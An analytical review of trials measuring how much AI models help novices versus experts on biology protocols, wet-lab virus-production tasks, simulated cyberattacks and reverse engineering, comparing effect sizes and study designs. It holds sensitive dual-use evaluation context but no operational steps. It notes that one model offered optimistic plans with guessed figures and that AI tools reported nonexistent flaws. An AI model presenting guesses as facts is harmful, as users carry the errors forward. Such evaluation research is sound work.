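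Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that it is unclear what score would have changed Anthropic's decision. He also doubts that these exercises would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His first objection seems right, because almost any moderate improvement can look like ordinary progress if no threshold is set beforehand.

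### Comparing results across studies

The studies differ in almost everything that affects the size of a gain.

| Study | Users | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 students | GPT-4, standard version | Five research tasks | Accuracy up 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs | GPT-4 without refusals | The same five tasks | Accuracy up 0.88 points, not significant |
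| Mouton, Lucas and Guest | 36 people in mixed teams | Two models from 2023 | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic | Novices, 8 to 10 per group | Claude Opus 4 | Plans to acquire a weapon | 25% without AI, 63% with it |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 novices | Several models from 2025 | Virology questions | 5% without AI, 28% with it |
| Anthropic | 18 PhD-level biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | Virology protocol | 37% of marks without AI, 64% with it |
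| Anthropic | 10 PhD-level biologists, no control group | Claude Mythos Preview | Catastrophic scenario | No credible plan |
| Anthropic | 5 teams of three, no control group | Claude Mythos 5 | Catastrophic scenario | Critical gaps in every plan |
| Anthropic | 3 specialist and 3 generalist teams, all with AI | Claude Mythos 5 | Crop protection | Two generalist teams beat all the specialists |
| Anthropic | 2 specialist and 3 generalist teams, all with AI | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Crop protection | Specialists slightly ahead |
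| Mowshowitz, quoting Anthropic | 16 people in each of two scenarios, all with AI | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Bacteriophage and rare-earth scenarios | Best report from specialists, none above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

Ratios are a misleading way to rank the rows with control groups, because the highest possible ratio depends on the starting score. AI multiplied the novices' virology score by 5.4, their acquisition score by 2.5, and the PhD-level biologists' protocol score by 1.7. The biologists started higher, so their ratio could not have exceeded 2.7, while the novices' virology ratio could have reached about 20. In percentage points, the biologists gained more on protocols (27) than the novices did on the virology questions (23).

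Percentage points don't solve the problem either, because a point on an exam isn't equivalent to a point on a protocol. The models also span three years, and if experts were given a later model, their gains will tend to look larger. Comparing ratios can mislead even when the trials are of the same kind. In Anthropic's protocol trials, the ratio was 1.97 with Opus 4.5 and 1.7 with Mythos Preview, although the protocols written with Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures. Each trial had its own control group, so the two ratios have different baselines.

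There is good evidence that AI helps novices on paper tasks and fairly good evidence that it helps PhD-level biologists, but there is no sound estimate of which group gains more. To settle this, a trial would need to give novices, technical users and experts the same task and the same current model, with a control group for each skill level. OpenAI's 2024 trial comes closest, but its experts and students used different versions of GPT-4.

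### Does AI help most where the user knows least?

According to Anthropic, several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently remarked that it "helps most where the user knows least". One of them warned that this impression may come partly from people not noticing errors outside their own field.

A hypothetical virologist asks a model for ten suggestions in virology and ten in engineering, a field she doesn't know. Six of the ten are right in each field. In virology, she already knew four of the right ones and spots all four errors, so she counts two suggestions as useful. In engineering, all ten are new to her and she notices no errors, so she counts ten. The model seems five times as useful in engineering, but it gave her only three times as many new and correct suggestions there (six rather than two), along with four errors that she will include in her plan.

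Whether she is better off depends on the task. If each good suggestion helps and a bad one does little harm, she gains most in engineering. If a single error ruins the plan, as in the protocol trial, she may gain nothing in engineering, however helpful the model felt. She can't tell these cases apart from her own rating, but a specialist who marks the plan without knowing how she wrote it can. In the trial of catastrophic scenarios, such specialists found technical gaps even in the highest-rated plans.

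The remark is also about experts working outside their own field, not novices. A virologist who knows little engineering still knows how experiments fail, what a reliable source looks like and when a number looks too good to be true. Someone with no scientific training lacks this knowledge, so the model may help them less than it helps a virologist working outside virology.

Tests of later models suggest the opposite of the remark. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model, although people without specialist knowledge also did better with it than with the internet alone. Technical staff at Anthropic who tried the same kind of exercise with Mythos 5.1 found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. Their plans were only marginally feasible.

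These observations may describe different things, since a user can gain most in an unfamiliar field, where they start from a low level, and still reach a better result in a familiar one. The testers chose their own questions and there was no control group within each field, so the observations don't directly measure how uplift varies with expertise.

The most specific evidence comes from Anthropic's observations of Mythos 5.1, which tended to offer optimistic plans and revise them readily when someone objected. Reviewers found tenfold scaling errors and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. An error can stay hidden on paper until a specialist marks the plan, whereas in a laboratory it can make an experiment fail. Even then, a novice may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

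## Biology at the laboratory bench

In a laboratory trial, participants have to carry out the AI's advice by hand, and the experiment either works or it doesn't. Such trials are slow and expensive, so there are few of them, and the public ones have mostly recruited novices.

### Active Site's trial

The largest study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. In summer 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could spend up to 156 hours working alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. Three core tasks used a harmless virus to model the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

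Novices in this trial had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biology or a related science. Many of them were therefore closer to OpenAI's "novice", who has a basic relevant technical background, than to someone with no scientific training.

Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out which procedure, equipment and supplies to use, and they could try as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The AI group could then use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues blocked AI for the internet group, including the AI answers in search results, so this control group was unusually close to the world without AI that is the baseline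 for some thresholds. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing (core) | 69% | 55% |
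| Molecular cloning: assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to 7, so AI is unlikely to have raised the completion rate by much more than 7 points. The result is far less informative as a ratio, because the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have more than doubled the novices' chance of success or cut it by three-quarters.

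Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise in the success rate from about 19% to 40%. They estimate that, because so few people in either group succeeded, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059 in a one-sided test for a benefit). People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was larger (80% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But having AI may have affected who kept attending, so the comparison of everyone as originally assigned is more reliable.

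After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related and allows for some people being better at everything. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be. If 12% of novices can do a task unaided, an effect at the top of the interval would raise that to 31%.

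People with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few persistent people can put one group ahead at many steps. For each task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

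### Forecasts of the result

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a gain of 15 points, which is well outside the trial's interval.

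| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though the groups were small. They misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI. They expected over four times as many novices to succeed unaided as did, but their forecasts with and without AI differed by 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. If so, specialists may also overestimate what a novice could do with a plan that looks sound on paper.

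Sixty-five forecasters answered a second survey after seeing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

### Did experience change the benefit?

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's benefit depended on prior biology experience and found no clear evidence that it did (P = 0.27). They could run the test only on cell culture because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

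The estimate leans towards skill levelling, with AI helping less experienced participants more. Across all participants, AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, and each extra standard deviation of experience multiplied AI's effect by 0.68. If the 1.8 applies to someone with average experience, the effect would be about 2.6 for someone one standard deviation below average and 1.2 for someone one above. But the interval around 0.68 runs from 0.34 to 1.36, so the data are also compatible with AI helping the more experienced participants most.

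The range of experience was also narrow. Participants rated their experience on a 30-point scale and averaged about 5, with a standard deviation of about 5. Someone one standard deviation above the average would score about 10 and still be a novice. On the cell culture part of the scale, the average was about half a point out of 6. Comparing people who have almost never done a task with people who have done it once or twice doesn't show how much AI would help someone who does it every week.

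Other differences between participants mattered more than experience. Those who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.9 per standard deviation), but there was no sign that the score changed how much they benefited from AI. People who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others. Nine people in the trial succeeded at both cloning and virus production, compared with the roughly four expected if the two were unrelated. Attendance explains part of this, since people who dropped out counted as failing every task they had not finished.

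Neither self-reported experience with AI nor the amount of text people exchanged with the models predicted success at cell culture. These are crude measures of skill with AI. For example, someone who is stuck may send more messages than someone who is doing well.

### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with the o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Everyone had two attempts at a three-day task with harmless bacteria.

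| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Even if AI made no difference, the AI group would lead by at least this much on the first attempt about one time in four. The gap also shrank after the second attempt, partly because the task was not hard enough to separate the groups. Specialists offered brief help to anyone in either group who got stuck, which would tend to hide an advantage from AI. The trial therefore measured how much AI helps novices who can also ask an expert, while Active Site's novices had nobody to ask.

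Romero-Severson and colleagues fairly call the result "consistent with skills-based uplift", but it is about as consistent with no such uplift. Participants complained that the model's long, detailed answers slowed them down.

### Missing skill or wrong advice

By mid-2025, novices with AI could outscore experts on written virology questions, but AI made little visible difference to whether novices completed Active Site's core tasks. One explanation is that the tasks require tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. The other is that the models gave bad advice and novices couldn't tell.

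*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos pilot, argues that the bottleneck in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. A correct written procedure can still fail if a novice can't turn it into the right small actions or doesn't know how to recover from a slip. The title refers to an early version of the pilot, in which a model that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Bad advice explains this example at least as well as lack of skill does, since manual skill couldn't have made up for the wrong instruction.

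Active Site's trial somewhat supports the tacit-knowledge explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group also came to see AI as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

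But 55% of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, even though the task depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. AI's benefit was also clearest on that task. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, we might expect AI to help least there.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure or recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, and they accept that this kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices.

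These estimates come from the writers' laboratory experience, not from a trial, and much of their supporting evidence concerns students, who usually have teachers. Still, the estimates fit Active Site's results reasonably well. Each participant had 156 hours available, or about four weeks of full-time work. In that time, most learned to measure liquids and keep cells alive, but fewer than one in five succeeded at cloning or virus production.

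The best evidence of bad advice comes from a reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The researchers, from SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to combine and how. This step can be done on a computer, so AI should have been able to help.

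Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people with AI had used workable supplies in their last attempt, although 56 of the 77 had requested the correct ones. Many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis counted what people requested, and because only 12 of the 56 completed the task, it made hands-on skill seem like the main obstacle.

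| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested supplies | 17 | 22% |
| Used an unworkable combination or method in their last attempt | 31 | 40% |
| Made a workable choice but did not complete the task | 17 | 22% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 16% |

Of the 29 with a workable choice, 12 succeeded, or 41%. In the original analysis, the equivalent figure was 12 of 56, or 21%.

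The 41% is probably higher than the whole group would have achieved with good advice, because the 29 were not a random sample. People who recognised the right choice, or got it from a model, may also have been more careful at the bench. Using the last attempt could inflate the figure further. Someone who chose correctly, failed by hand and then switched to a wrong choice would count as a failure of choice, even though the original cause was a lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed anyway, and say only that the success rate could be "as high as 41%".

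We can still put rough limits on how much the bad choices mattered. If all 60 people who requested supplies had made a workable choice, the result would have depended on the manual skill of the 31 who chose badly. If none of them had the necessary skill, 12 people would still have succeeded, or 16% of the AI group. If they were as capable as the 29 who chose well, about 25 people would have succeeded, or 32%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so better choices could have produced anything from no uplift to a gain of about 14 points on this task.

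The internet group had to make the same choice, so explaining the lack of uplift also requires comparing them with the AI group. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI requested supplies sooner, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. AI therefore seems to have helped people start sooner without making them more likely to be right. This comparison uses the original, looser definition of a correct request, so a stricter one might give a different result.

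The reanalysis is good evidence that tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle, and in cloning it may not have been the largest. But the reanalysis doesn't show that manual skill was unimportant, since more than half of the people who made a workable choice still failed.

An experienced molecular biologist would probably have noticed many of the wrong choices. Better models should reduce that advantage over novices, but may do little to reduce experts' advantage in manual skill.

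### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The newer models also give much better answers to poorly written prompts. This matters especially for novices, who are more likely than trained biologists to leave out a detail the model needs.

These findings concern the quality of the advice, which nobody had to carry out. They make it likely that a repeat of Active Site's trial would find more uplift in choosing components, but not necessarily in the work that follows. Forecasters predicted a 7% success rate with 2026 models without this evidence, so their forecast may be too low.

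Newer models still often fail to plan a whole experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of tests published in October, measures how well models design complete cloning procedures. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the time. Most of its failures were errors that an experienced molecular biologist would catch in a routine check, and few came from missing basic knowledge. This result is compatible with Active Site's finding, because its participants chose components from a short list, which is a much narrower problem.

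The same tests suggest how much a user's expertise could still matter. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once. A user who takes the first plan will get a correct one about 27% of the time, while one who asks for ten plans and can always recognise a correct one could reach 72%. Real experts would fall short of that. A novice could learn something by trying a plan and seeing it fail, but each failure at the bench can take days.

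### The missing trial of trained biologists

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public randomised trial of how much AI helps trained biologists at the bench. Claims about whether experts or novices gain more from AI in laboratory work can therefore draw on trial evidence only for novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and says only that uplift "may" depend on baseline expertise.

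Active Site suggests extending its method to other skill levels, such as PhD students. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, explains in an essay for METR why this would be hard. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Success is also harder to define when the work is new, as it would be for thresholds about novel weapons, than when participants follow an established procedure. Righetti thinks that researchers should start piloting such trials now, and that staff with the right skills are scarcer than money.

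Experts also differ from one another more than novices do. Someone with three years of laboratory work and someone with twenty may both count as experts. If the groups are small, one could easily end up with more of the stronger experts by chance. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half start with AI and half without, so that any benefit from practice affects both conditions equally.

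If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial, which compares people with themselves, needs only about a fifth as many participants as an ordinary trial to measure the average gain with the same precision, so 30 experts could replace 150. But the two tasks have to be equally hard, and each expert has to give twice as much time. People who start with AI may also learn something that helps them later without it, as the customer support agents did, which would make the measured gain too small.

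A trial testing whether experts gain more from AI than novices would also need novices to attempt the same tasks, but few tasks suit both groups. Experienced biologists might complete Active Site's tasks almost every time without help, and nearly every novice would fail at tasks hard enough to challenge experienced biologists.

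## Cyberattack and reverse-engineering trials across skill levels

Skill levels are easier to compare in computer security than in laboratory biology. A simulated attack takes hours instead of weeks and splits into stages, so a novice who doesn't finish can still earn partial credit. Most trials borrow their tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a practice system or take apart a practice program to find a hidden piece of text.

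In three studies, people at two skill levels attempted the same tasks with and without AI. The less skilled group seems to have gained more in all three, but only one of the gains is clearly distinguishable from chance.

### Meta's trial with Llama 3

The earliest of these studies, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), tested a model that is now long out of date. It came out in July 2024, when Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, and reported a trial with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking systems to test their security. The other half, whom the researchers call novices, had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux terminal. In the terms used for capability thresholds, they were therefore technical users, close to OpenAI's "novice".

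Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking another with a search engine and Llama 3 without its safeguards. Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases, from scanning the target to taking full control of it, and checked people's progress against records of what they typed.

The novices completed 39 phases with AI and 32 without it, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer with AI. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). The novices' gain was also small in absolute terms. The 31 novices could have completed 124 phases in each hour, and they completed 26% of them without AI and 31% with it, a difference of less than a quarter of a phase per person. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

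Participants always worked for an hour without AI and then an hour with it. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine people attacked first, which controls for differences in difficulty between the machines but not for practice or fatigue. Novices probably have more to learn from an hour's practice than experts do, so practice alone could have produced a gain for the novices and none for the experts. A control group working both hours without AI would have shown how much people improved through practice. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the change came from AI, chance or bias.

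People's impressions were more favourable than their results. 22 of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said they had learned faster or more efficiently with AI, though one expert thought the model was "as bad as I am" at the task. How helpful people found the model was almost unrelated to how much time they saved.

### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

RAND's trial used newer models and a separate control group. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned it to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 novices and technical users who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The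 trial had no expert group, though some of the technical users had a background in security, according to RAND's follow-up report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

Participants had eight hours to work on challenges that included three complete attack chains, in which each step makes the next one possible. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical users. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the results there don't show which group gained more.

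Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for a larger gain among novices as limited, and their estimates were generally not significant. A rough calculation supports their caution. If the 157 people formed four equal groups, and the completion rates on the easiest chain were all between 20% and 50%, the 13-point difference between the two gains would be less than one standard error. Even with the group sizes and completion rates that minimise chance error, it would be about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance.

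The novices' true gain could still be large. If their completion rate rose from 20% to 38%, the interval around their gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. A ceiling effect could also have hidden some of the technical users' gain on this chain.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical users were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. These averages leave out people who never finished, so they may understate how much AI helped novices.

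Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how much help people could get from commercial chatbots with safeguards, whereas Meta's trial used a model without them.

Refusals may hold novices back more than other users. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 players who used an AI assistant during a live 24-hour competition. About half had little or no experience using AI on security problems, but their chats contained 91% of the refusals. One of these novices had asked outright for a target's social security number. If RAND's novices were also this blunt, they might have gained more without safeguards.

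### Help in getting started and help in carrying out the attack

Aguirre and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could help someone through an attack chain. "Onboarding" uplift gets people started by giving them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. "Execution" uplift improves their performance on every step. The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain, which the researchers interpret as onboarding uplift.

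A novice who has never used a command line may give up before reaching the first real problem. A chatbot can explain the task and which tool to open, as many times as needed. A technical user already knows this, so AI that helps mainly with getting started will help novices more, even if it helps neither group later on. This would be a form of skill levelling, but novices could still be far from completing an attack.

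Meta's results are roughly consistent with this account. Among its novices, the largest visible gap between the two hours was in the second phase, identifying a possible weakness, and nobody completed the fourth. Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial also started sooner with AI. They requested their supplies earlier but were no more likely to request the right ones.

However, AI may still be helping on later questions even if the gains there are smaller. Suppose 100 novices work without AI and another 100 work with it. Without AI, 40 answer the first question, and 60% of those 40 answer the second. With AI, 70 answer the first question, including 30 weaker novices who would have only a 30% chance on the second without help. If AI also raises everyone's chance on the second question by 10 percentage points, 28 of the 40 stronger novices and 12 of the 30 weaker ones answer it. That is 40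 of the 70, or about 57%, compared with 60% in the group without AI.

Among people who reached the second question, 57% of those with AI succeeded, slightly below the 60% of those without it. Comparing only these people would make AI look useless on that question, even though it helped every one of those who had it. Counting everyone in each group gives 40 successes with AI and 24 without it. Of the 16 extra successes, nine come from getting more people started and seven from help with the second question itself.

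Floor effects make it even harder to detect whether AI helped with later steps. RAND's results are therefore better evidence that AI helped novices get started than that it did little for them afterwards.

It is also unclear how much of the onboarding uplift would apply to real attackers. Volunteers lose little by giving up, so a chatbot's encouragement may matter a great deal to them, while someone determined to attack a particular target may not need it. But AI could turn people with a passing interest into attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers try to prevent this and that companies prepare for more persistent attackers.

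### Reverse engineering

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders to understand malicious software. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) compared 24 self-described novices with 24 self-described experts. The novices averaged two years of experience and the experts six, so the novices were not beginners in the ordinary sense.

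Each participant studied two programs of similar difficulty, and the researchers chose at random which one came with AI. Participants could read the code but not run it. With AI, they could click to get a summary of a function (a self-contained piece of the program), better names for its parts or a list of possible flaws. They could also chat freely with the AI. Most of the models dated from 2024, and the default was GPT-4o.

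Participants then explained in writing how someone could retrieve the hidden text. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points. Basque and colleagues divided the score by the minutes spent to get a comprehension rate. Novices averaged about 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). Experts averaged about 0.08 and showed no significant change.

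(The paper elsewhere gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the increase much smaller. That figure probably includes the sessions with AI, because the scores reported alongside it match the averages for all sessions.)

Novices with AI were not significantly different from experts, but with 24 people in each group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. There is also no direct test of whether novices gained more than experts. The novices' gain (p = 0.03) was about 2.2 times its standard error. If the experts' gain had a similar standard error, the difference between the two gains would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, even if the experts had gained nothing. The researchers also analysed each person's two sessions as if they came from different people, which loses some of the precision gained by having everyone work with and without AI.

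The comprehension rate combines understanding and speed by dividing points earned by minutes spent. Someone who stops after ten minutes with one point has a rate of 0.1, while someone who earns all eight points in 100 minutes has a lower rate, 0.08, despite being far more useful to an employer or an attacker. Across all sessions, with and without AI, novices averaged 3.1 points out of 8 and experts 4.8, so partial understanding was common in both groups.

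### Why novices gained more from AI than experts

Much of AI's help came from recognising standard algorithms, which are published procedures for jobs such as compressing or encrypting data. For functions that used these algorithms, the models gave the correct name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. The models were no better than people at naming other functions. A novice may spend a long time working line by line through a standard algorithm that an expert may recognise quickly.

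The scoring probably exaggerated this advantage. Five of the 14 specific points available across the two programs were for naming standard algorithms, which AI was especially good at. The gain might have been smaller if points had been given only for explaining how to retrieve the hidden text.

With AI, experts were more than twice as fast on four functions that implemented standard algorithms. But they spent at least three times as long on two functions written specially for the programs, so their overall rate barely changed. Basque and colleagues conclude that experts moved their effort to the harder code. This is plausible, but the extra time might also have gone on checking bad suggestions. A summary of the study from EURECOM, one of the institutions involved, emphasises the time spent checking AI output and compares the result with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers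 down.

Around 95% of the requests to the AI used instructions that the researchers had written for the tool, so users had to choose which function to ask about but rarely had to word the request themselves. These good instructions probably removed part of the experts' advantage over novices.

This could also explain why experience with AI predicted performance in the live competition but not in the reverse-engineering study. In the competition, players had to write their own requests, and those with more AI experience succeeded on 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. Tang and colleagues found that the best players gave the assistant their own theories and relevant details about the system. Weaker players often pasted in the whole problem and asked for a solution, and some on the lowest-scoring teams did so repeatedly, with a success rate of only 13%.

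The evidence from the competition is weaker than it looks, because Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by the number of security problems a player had solved with AI. Someone who has solved more than ten probably knows something about security too. The study also had no control group. But it does suggest that novices can gain by asking a model to teach them, as well as by copying its answers. One player with no experience in any of the competition's subjects used the assistant to learn the missing concepts, solved several problems, and came second among the inexperienced players.

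AI helped the average novice in the reverse-engineering study, but many still struggled. Five of the ten people with the highest comprehension rates in their AI session were novices, as were nine of the ten with the lowest. The top ten asked about each function 1.7 times, compared with 3.4 for the bottom ten, and used AI less on long functions. Asking less might not have helped the bottom ten, since people who are stuck tend to ask more.

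### When AI reports flaws that don't exist

AI was least reliable at finding security flaws. Three participants described a nonexistent flaw that the AI had suggested, and each spent more than three times the average time on the function in question. People who used the flaw-finding feature more tended to understand the program less, though some may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

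The paper reports misunderstandings of any kind in 20 of the 96 written explanations, split evenly between sessions with and without AI. This doesn't support the claim in EURECOM's summary that AI led people to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. AI didn't make misunderstandings more common overall, but it did introduce a kind that nobody had without it, and that kind set people back.

Expertise offered only limited protection against false reports of flaws. According to EURECOM, experts often followed them too, sometimes spending much longer on them than they would have without AI. Proving that a flaw doesn't exist can take longer than noticing a real one, so even someone who distrusts the model may lose time to a confident false report.

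### Comparing the trials

| Study | Less skilled group | More skilled group | Measure | Change for less skilled | Change for more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 31 technical staff | 31 security experts | Attack phases completed | 22% more, not significant | 6% fewer, not significant |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices | Technical users | Completion of the easiest attack chain | 18 points higher | 5 points higher |
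| Basque and colleagues | 24 people averaging two years' experience | 24 people averaging six years' experience | Comprehension rate | About 98% higher, significant | No significant change |

All three results lean towards skill levelling, but they would all lean that way by chance one time in eight if AI helped both groups equally and each study were equally likely to lean either way. Their agreement therefore adds only a little support, and each result is uncertain on its own.

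The studies also cover different ranges of skill. The more skilled group in RAND's trial, the technical users, may have resembled the less skilled group in Meta's, the "novices". Only RAND's trial included people below that level, and it had no experts. None of the three studies gave beginners, technical users and experts the same task, so they can't show how AI's benefit changes across the whole range.

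Data from a larger competition seem to support both patterns. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, found that teams using AI had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams, which suggests that weaker teams gain more. Yet Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that in the same competition AI raised the number of tasks completed in a given time by up to 1.4 times overall and up to 4.1 times among elite teams.

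So the choice of measure again affects who appears to gain more. Neither comparison estimates uplift well, because the 120 teams with AI and the 958 without it were not randomly assigned. The top 5% is also a poor measure of baseline expertise if it is based on results in this competition, since AI may be the only reason some teams ranked that high.

### Understanding a program and completing an attack

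Less skilled users gain most clearly in understanding code, which is only one part of some attacks. An attacker also has to find a flaw that matters, turn it into an exploit that works on the target, and deal with whatever goes wrong. Participants in the reverse-engineering study had to explain a method in writing but not use it. Like the attack plans in the biology trials, their explanations could earn most of the marks despite a gap that would have stopped a real attempt.

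Faster understanding may not save much time overall either. If an attacker spends three hours of a ten-hour attack reading code, doubling the reading speed saves an hour and a half, or 15%. That doesn't help if they get stuck at a later step. AI was also worst at finding flaws, the step that turns an understanding of the program into a way of attacking it.

RAND's trial is the better evidence on whether a person with a chatbot could complete an attack, and almost nobody completed its harder attack chains. But its practice targets had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attacker. Its participants also had to carry out the chatbot's advice themselves. Sperisen and colleagues found that AI agents available in April 2026 could solve all of the same challenges with little human guidance, so that limit matters less now.

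## When an AI agent does the whole task

Delegation means handing a whole task to an AI agent instead of doing it with AI advice. An agent can run commands, read the results and try again, so it can carry out its own plan. In most of the trials so far, a person had to carry out the plan, and skilled users could keep an advantage at that step even when the AI's advice was good.

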